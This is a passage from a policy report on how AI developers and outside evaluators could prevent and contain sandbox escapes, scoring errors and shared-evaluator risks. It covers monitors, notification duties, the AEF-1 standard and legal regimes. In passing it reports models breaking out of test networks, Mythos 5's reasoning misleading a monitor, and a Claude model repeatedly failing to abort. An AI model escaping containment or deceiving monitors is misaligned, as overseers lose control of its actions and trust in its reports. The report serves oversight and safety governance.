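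Review by both developer and evaluator is useful mainly if they look at different evidence. Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, and a second reviewer reading the same reasoning might have made the same mistake. The evaluator could watch the network while the developer reads the transcripts, and either could stop the run. People also have to act on the warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags on its training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use.

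Network logging would probably have changed the Irregular case more than any other form of review. It is standard security practice and costs little beyond storage and someone to respond. National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* reports that researchers think people largely know how to secure test environments but are discouraged by cost and competitive pressure.

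### Limiting how far an error spreads

Evaluators decide whether to stage changes and separate environments, but a developer can also limit the spread of an error. Evaluators usually access an unreleased model through the developer's servers, so the developer could watch for escapes there and cut off the model at any test site.

Anthropic has built a monitor of this kind for its own evaluations. If a model aggressively probes the boundaries of a test or unexpectedly gets online, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Using it for outside tests would protect Anthropic's models from mistakes at several evaluators at once. It would also let Anthropic see how evaluators test its models, which some evaluators would resist. The monitor might also end legitimate hacking attempts, making a model look less capable. If every evaluator relied on the monitor, a flaw in it would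 be a shared cause of failure.

The UK AI Security Institute offers evaluators free tools that are a less intrusive way to limit damage. It says its toolkit for Inspect has three options for isolating test machines, including strong separation between virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. The tools make a secure environment easier to build, but its security still depends on local settings, as Kimi K3's access to GitHub showed.

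### Warning the other clients

Irregular told OpenAI within two days about a fault that Anthropic had found, although no public rule obliged it to tell OpenAI, Google or Meta. A contract could require an evaluator to report such a fault by a deadline, for example within 24 hours, to every client whose tests used the affected component.

Confidentiality agreements complicate such warnings. An evaluator may not be allowed to reveal who its other clients are, let alone that a rival's unreleased model broke into a company. But recipients mostly need to know which environment or script the fault affected, between which dates, and what to look for in their records. A notice can contain all of that without naming a client or model. Transcripts are more sensitive, and Irregular wants organisations to agree on a framework for sharing them before an incident. OpenAI promised in August to consider clearer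 procedures for notification and escalation.

Developers also have to notify evaluators of the faults they find. Anthropic found the fault first and told Irregular three days after identifying the incidents, so Irregular could not warn anyone until then. Developers should therefore have the same deadline as evaluators for reporting a fault. Nobody has a complete list of the users of free software such as Inspect, so the maintainers have to publish a warning about any fault in it.

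Aviation has separate systems for faults in shared equipment and for mistakes that people might prefer to hide. In the US, a manufacturer that discovers certain dangerous defects in an aircraft or part must normally report them to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to every operator of the affected type. Reports about human error go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days.

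AI evaluation could use something like aviation's directives and confidential reports. Directives would suit a faulty network template or scoring script that several developers depend on, and confidential reports would suit near misses. In January, a Claude model lost its target and repeatedly failed to abort its task, which was odd enough to deserve a report even if nobody had noticed the break-in. Someone investigating that report might have found the open connection six months sooner. But anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because there are so few AI developers and evaluators that technical details could identify them.

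Banks share warnings about attacks through FS-ISAC, an industry association, and report serious technology failures to their supervisors. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* compares AI testing with software security and calls for legal protection for outside evaluators. An evaluator that fears a lawsuit or the loss of access has a reason to describe its mistakes as narrowly as possible.

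In the Irregular case, a duty to warn would have changed little for the other developers, because they learned of the fault within days of its discovery. It could have had a larger effect on public disclosure. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) pointed out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that no independent institution would have found the incidents or required anyone to disclose them. Google said nothing publicly for seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, which supports their point.

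### Keeping a substitute ready

Besides a signed contract, a substitute evaluator needs approved staff, secure access to the model and a test environment it has already checked. The developer pays for capacity it may never use and trusts another organisation with its secrets. After a measurement error, having someone else rescore the first evaluator's saved records may cost less than using a substitute.

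Anthropic paused all outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters. A standby evaluator would not have shortened the pause much, because Anthropic had stopped trusting its evaluators' environments in general, not only those of the evaluator Irregular. Anthropic's internal cyber tests stopped only briefly and then filled the gap, but this left Anthropic as the only judge of its models' hacking ability. To keep outside testing going when one evaluator fails, a developer has to inspect a second evaluator's environment beforehand.

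### What the companies have delivered

| Organisation | Change or promise | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rules for outside cyber testers | In use since outside tests resumed in August |
| Anthropic | Investigation by METR | Agreement signed, findings not yet public |
| OpenAI | Review of scope, isolation, stop conditions and incident notices in outside tests | Announced in August, with no promise to publish the result |
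| Irregular | Internet access cut off | Done by August 7 |
| Irregular | Documented setups, repeated name checks, more log review | Announced in August, without dates |
| Irregular | White paper on safe cyber testing | Not yet out |
| Meta | Retrospective on its incident | Promised for after its investigation |

Anthropic has done the most that outsiders can assess, because its rules are specific enough that a reader can ask whether an evaluator follows them. It says it also follows them internally. But it has not described how it verifies that evaluators comply, and if an evaluator only promised to check its network, the original problem would recur. OpenAI said it would review its approach "in the coming weeks" and bring together evaluators, national institutes and other developers. The embedded assessments it announced in November cover other subjects.

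Because developers share evaluators, the rules one developer sets can also improve testing for its competitors. If Irregular checks its standard network to satisfy Anthropic, OpenAI benefits too. But if Anthropic's list omits a common fault and everyone adopts the list, several evaluators may stop looking for that fault.

### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, has tried to set a standard for the whole field. Transluce's *Governance* dates the standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, to December 4, 2025. AEF-1 covers evaluators' independence, their access and the openness of their reports. It includes a checklist that evaluators can complete and publish, with items such as whether the developer exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and whether anyone on the team also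 works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these rules leave large gaps. The employment question covers only simultaneous work, so it misses people who recently left a developer or are negotiating for a job there. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't bar a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator, and that it can't address an evaluator's fear of losing future access.

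Some of Bak-Coleman's examples are stronger than others. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment of Anthropic's research, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The question has a gap because it doesn't cover job discussions, but Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosure, which went beyond what the checklist required. He also notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, before Goodfire became an assessor at OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

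Members of the forum answered his first article by pointing him to AEF-1. The second appeared on December 3, so there has been little time for a detailed reply. Disclosing recent employment would be easy and would put little burden on evaluators. Excluding everyone with such a connection would have much greater drawbacks in a field with so few specialists, and could leave developers with even fewer evaluators to choose from.

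The disputed clauses cover an evaluator's relationships with a developer or its competitors, not technical setup or concentration. An evaluator could satisfy all of them even with an open internet connection, a broken grader and every leading developer as a client. In its September letter, the forum asks each company to embed several organisations. This comes closer to addressing concentration, but the letter sets no limit on how many companies may choose the same ones. The forum also wants embedded evaluators to examine significant incidents of real-world harm.

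Government institutes have left a similar gap. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives advice to third-party evaluators but excludes tests of AI agents, including the configuration of sandboxes, from its scope. The Irregular incidents came to light the same month.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers no longer pick their own. This body could require connection checks and known-answer tests, and notice when one evaluator had too many clients. If it prescribed a single method, however, every evaluator could make the same mistake, so it would do better to require evidence that a test works.

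### What the laws require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most direct provision on outside evaluation. Developers that sign it commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. The code is voluntary, though signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025. The code defines independence by the evaluator's ties to the developer, so several developers could meet the requirement using the same evaluator.

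Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, welcomed draft provisions that would give these evaluations access to model weights, the computers that host the model, and everything available to the developer's employees. Evaluators with that access would not need an invitation from the developer, and they could provide a useful second opinion if they did more than rerun the tests that the developer's evaluators had used.

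California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to hire any. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-ins during Irregular's tests probably did not qualify.

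New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, but it sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates a state office to oversee developers. The act doesn't require outside evaluation either. Illinois requires an annual audit, but the audit might not involve rerunning any tests.

The FRONTIER Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would do more to change the market. Freedman and Hadfield, who support it, described the August version as creating licensed "independent verification organisations" that would judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. They expect the bill to attract new evaluators and insurers. Lawmakers have since revised it. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the revised bill would create a regulator in the Commerce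 Department that could block dangerous models, but it would set no binding federal safety standards. A licensing authority could see which evaluators serve which developers and could require a check of test networks as a condition of the licence.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. It also calls on companies to ensure that their models do not hack systems in unintended ways. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves".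 Trump called the accord morally binding.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound. She also recommends independent quality review of the assessors, which could catch errors that a conflict-of-interest rule would miss.

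None of these laws and proposals, in the provisions described here, limits how many developers may depend on one evaluator.

### How financial regulators supervise shared suppliers

Banks similarly depend on a few cloud and software companies, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) addresses this dependence. Since January 2025, financial firms have had to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Before they entrust an important function to a supplier, they must consider whether that supplier would be hard to replace and whether they already rely on it too much. They also need an exit plan.

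EU supervisors combine the registers to find suppliers whose failure would affect many firms at once. In November 2025 they designated 19 as critical, including companies in the Amazon, Google and Microsoft groups. Supervisors can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes. A supplier may decline a recommendation, but national authorities can make banks suspend their use of its service as a last resort.

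The UK's regime for critical third parties, whose rules also took effect in January 2025, lets the Treasury designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must test how it would cope with serious disruption. It must also report major incidents to the regulators and affected clients, a duty close to what an evaluator's clients need.

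A similar test would single out Irregular, which has four leading developers as clients and few obvious substitutes. An inspector could have asked for proof that its networks were isolated, and would have had less reason than a client to assume that someone else had checked. Registers would also let a regulator calculate how concentrated evaluation is in each risk area, if developers reported in confidence which evaluators they used for each risk.

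Copying all of the financial rules would be expensive. Amazon can afford a department to deal with regulators, but an evaluator of METR's size might struggle to. Heavy reporting duties could drive small evaluators out of the market and leave developers relying on even fewer. The financial rules also focus on keeping services secure and running. An evaluator that delivered a wrong score on time might pass a resilience test, so inspectors would also have to examine its graders and its results on tests with known answers. A register of evaluators and a duty to notify clients would be a cheaper start.

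### Which measures address which failures

| Measure | Containment errors | Measurement errors | False redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written setup with evidence of checks | Helps if somebody tests the network | Helps with model versions and settings | Reveals shared components if a developer compares two setups |
| Isolation check before every run | Strong, if it covers every route | Little effect, except on leaked answers | Prevents evaluators from sharing an untested assumption |
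| Known-answer tests | Only as drills for alarms | Strong for scoring faults | Weak if evaluators share the test cases |
| Log review by developer and evaluator | Strong if it includes network traffic | Moderate, since wrong scores look normal | Helps if the two use different evidence |
| Developer's monitor on all outside tests | Strong, but adds a shared component | None, and may lower scores | None |
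| Duty to notify clients | Limits repeats after discovery | Lets clients recheck old results | Helps if notices name the shared component |
| Substitute evaluator | Keeps testing going, but adds an environment to secure | Allows a repeat or rescoring | Helps only if its methods and tools differ |
| Conflict-of-interest rules such as AEF-1 | None | Little effect on honest mistakes | Can reveal shared owners or staff |
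| Register and supervision of critical evaluators | Moderate, through inspections | Moderate, if inspectors examine the scoring | Can reveal overlaps that no single developer sees |
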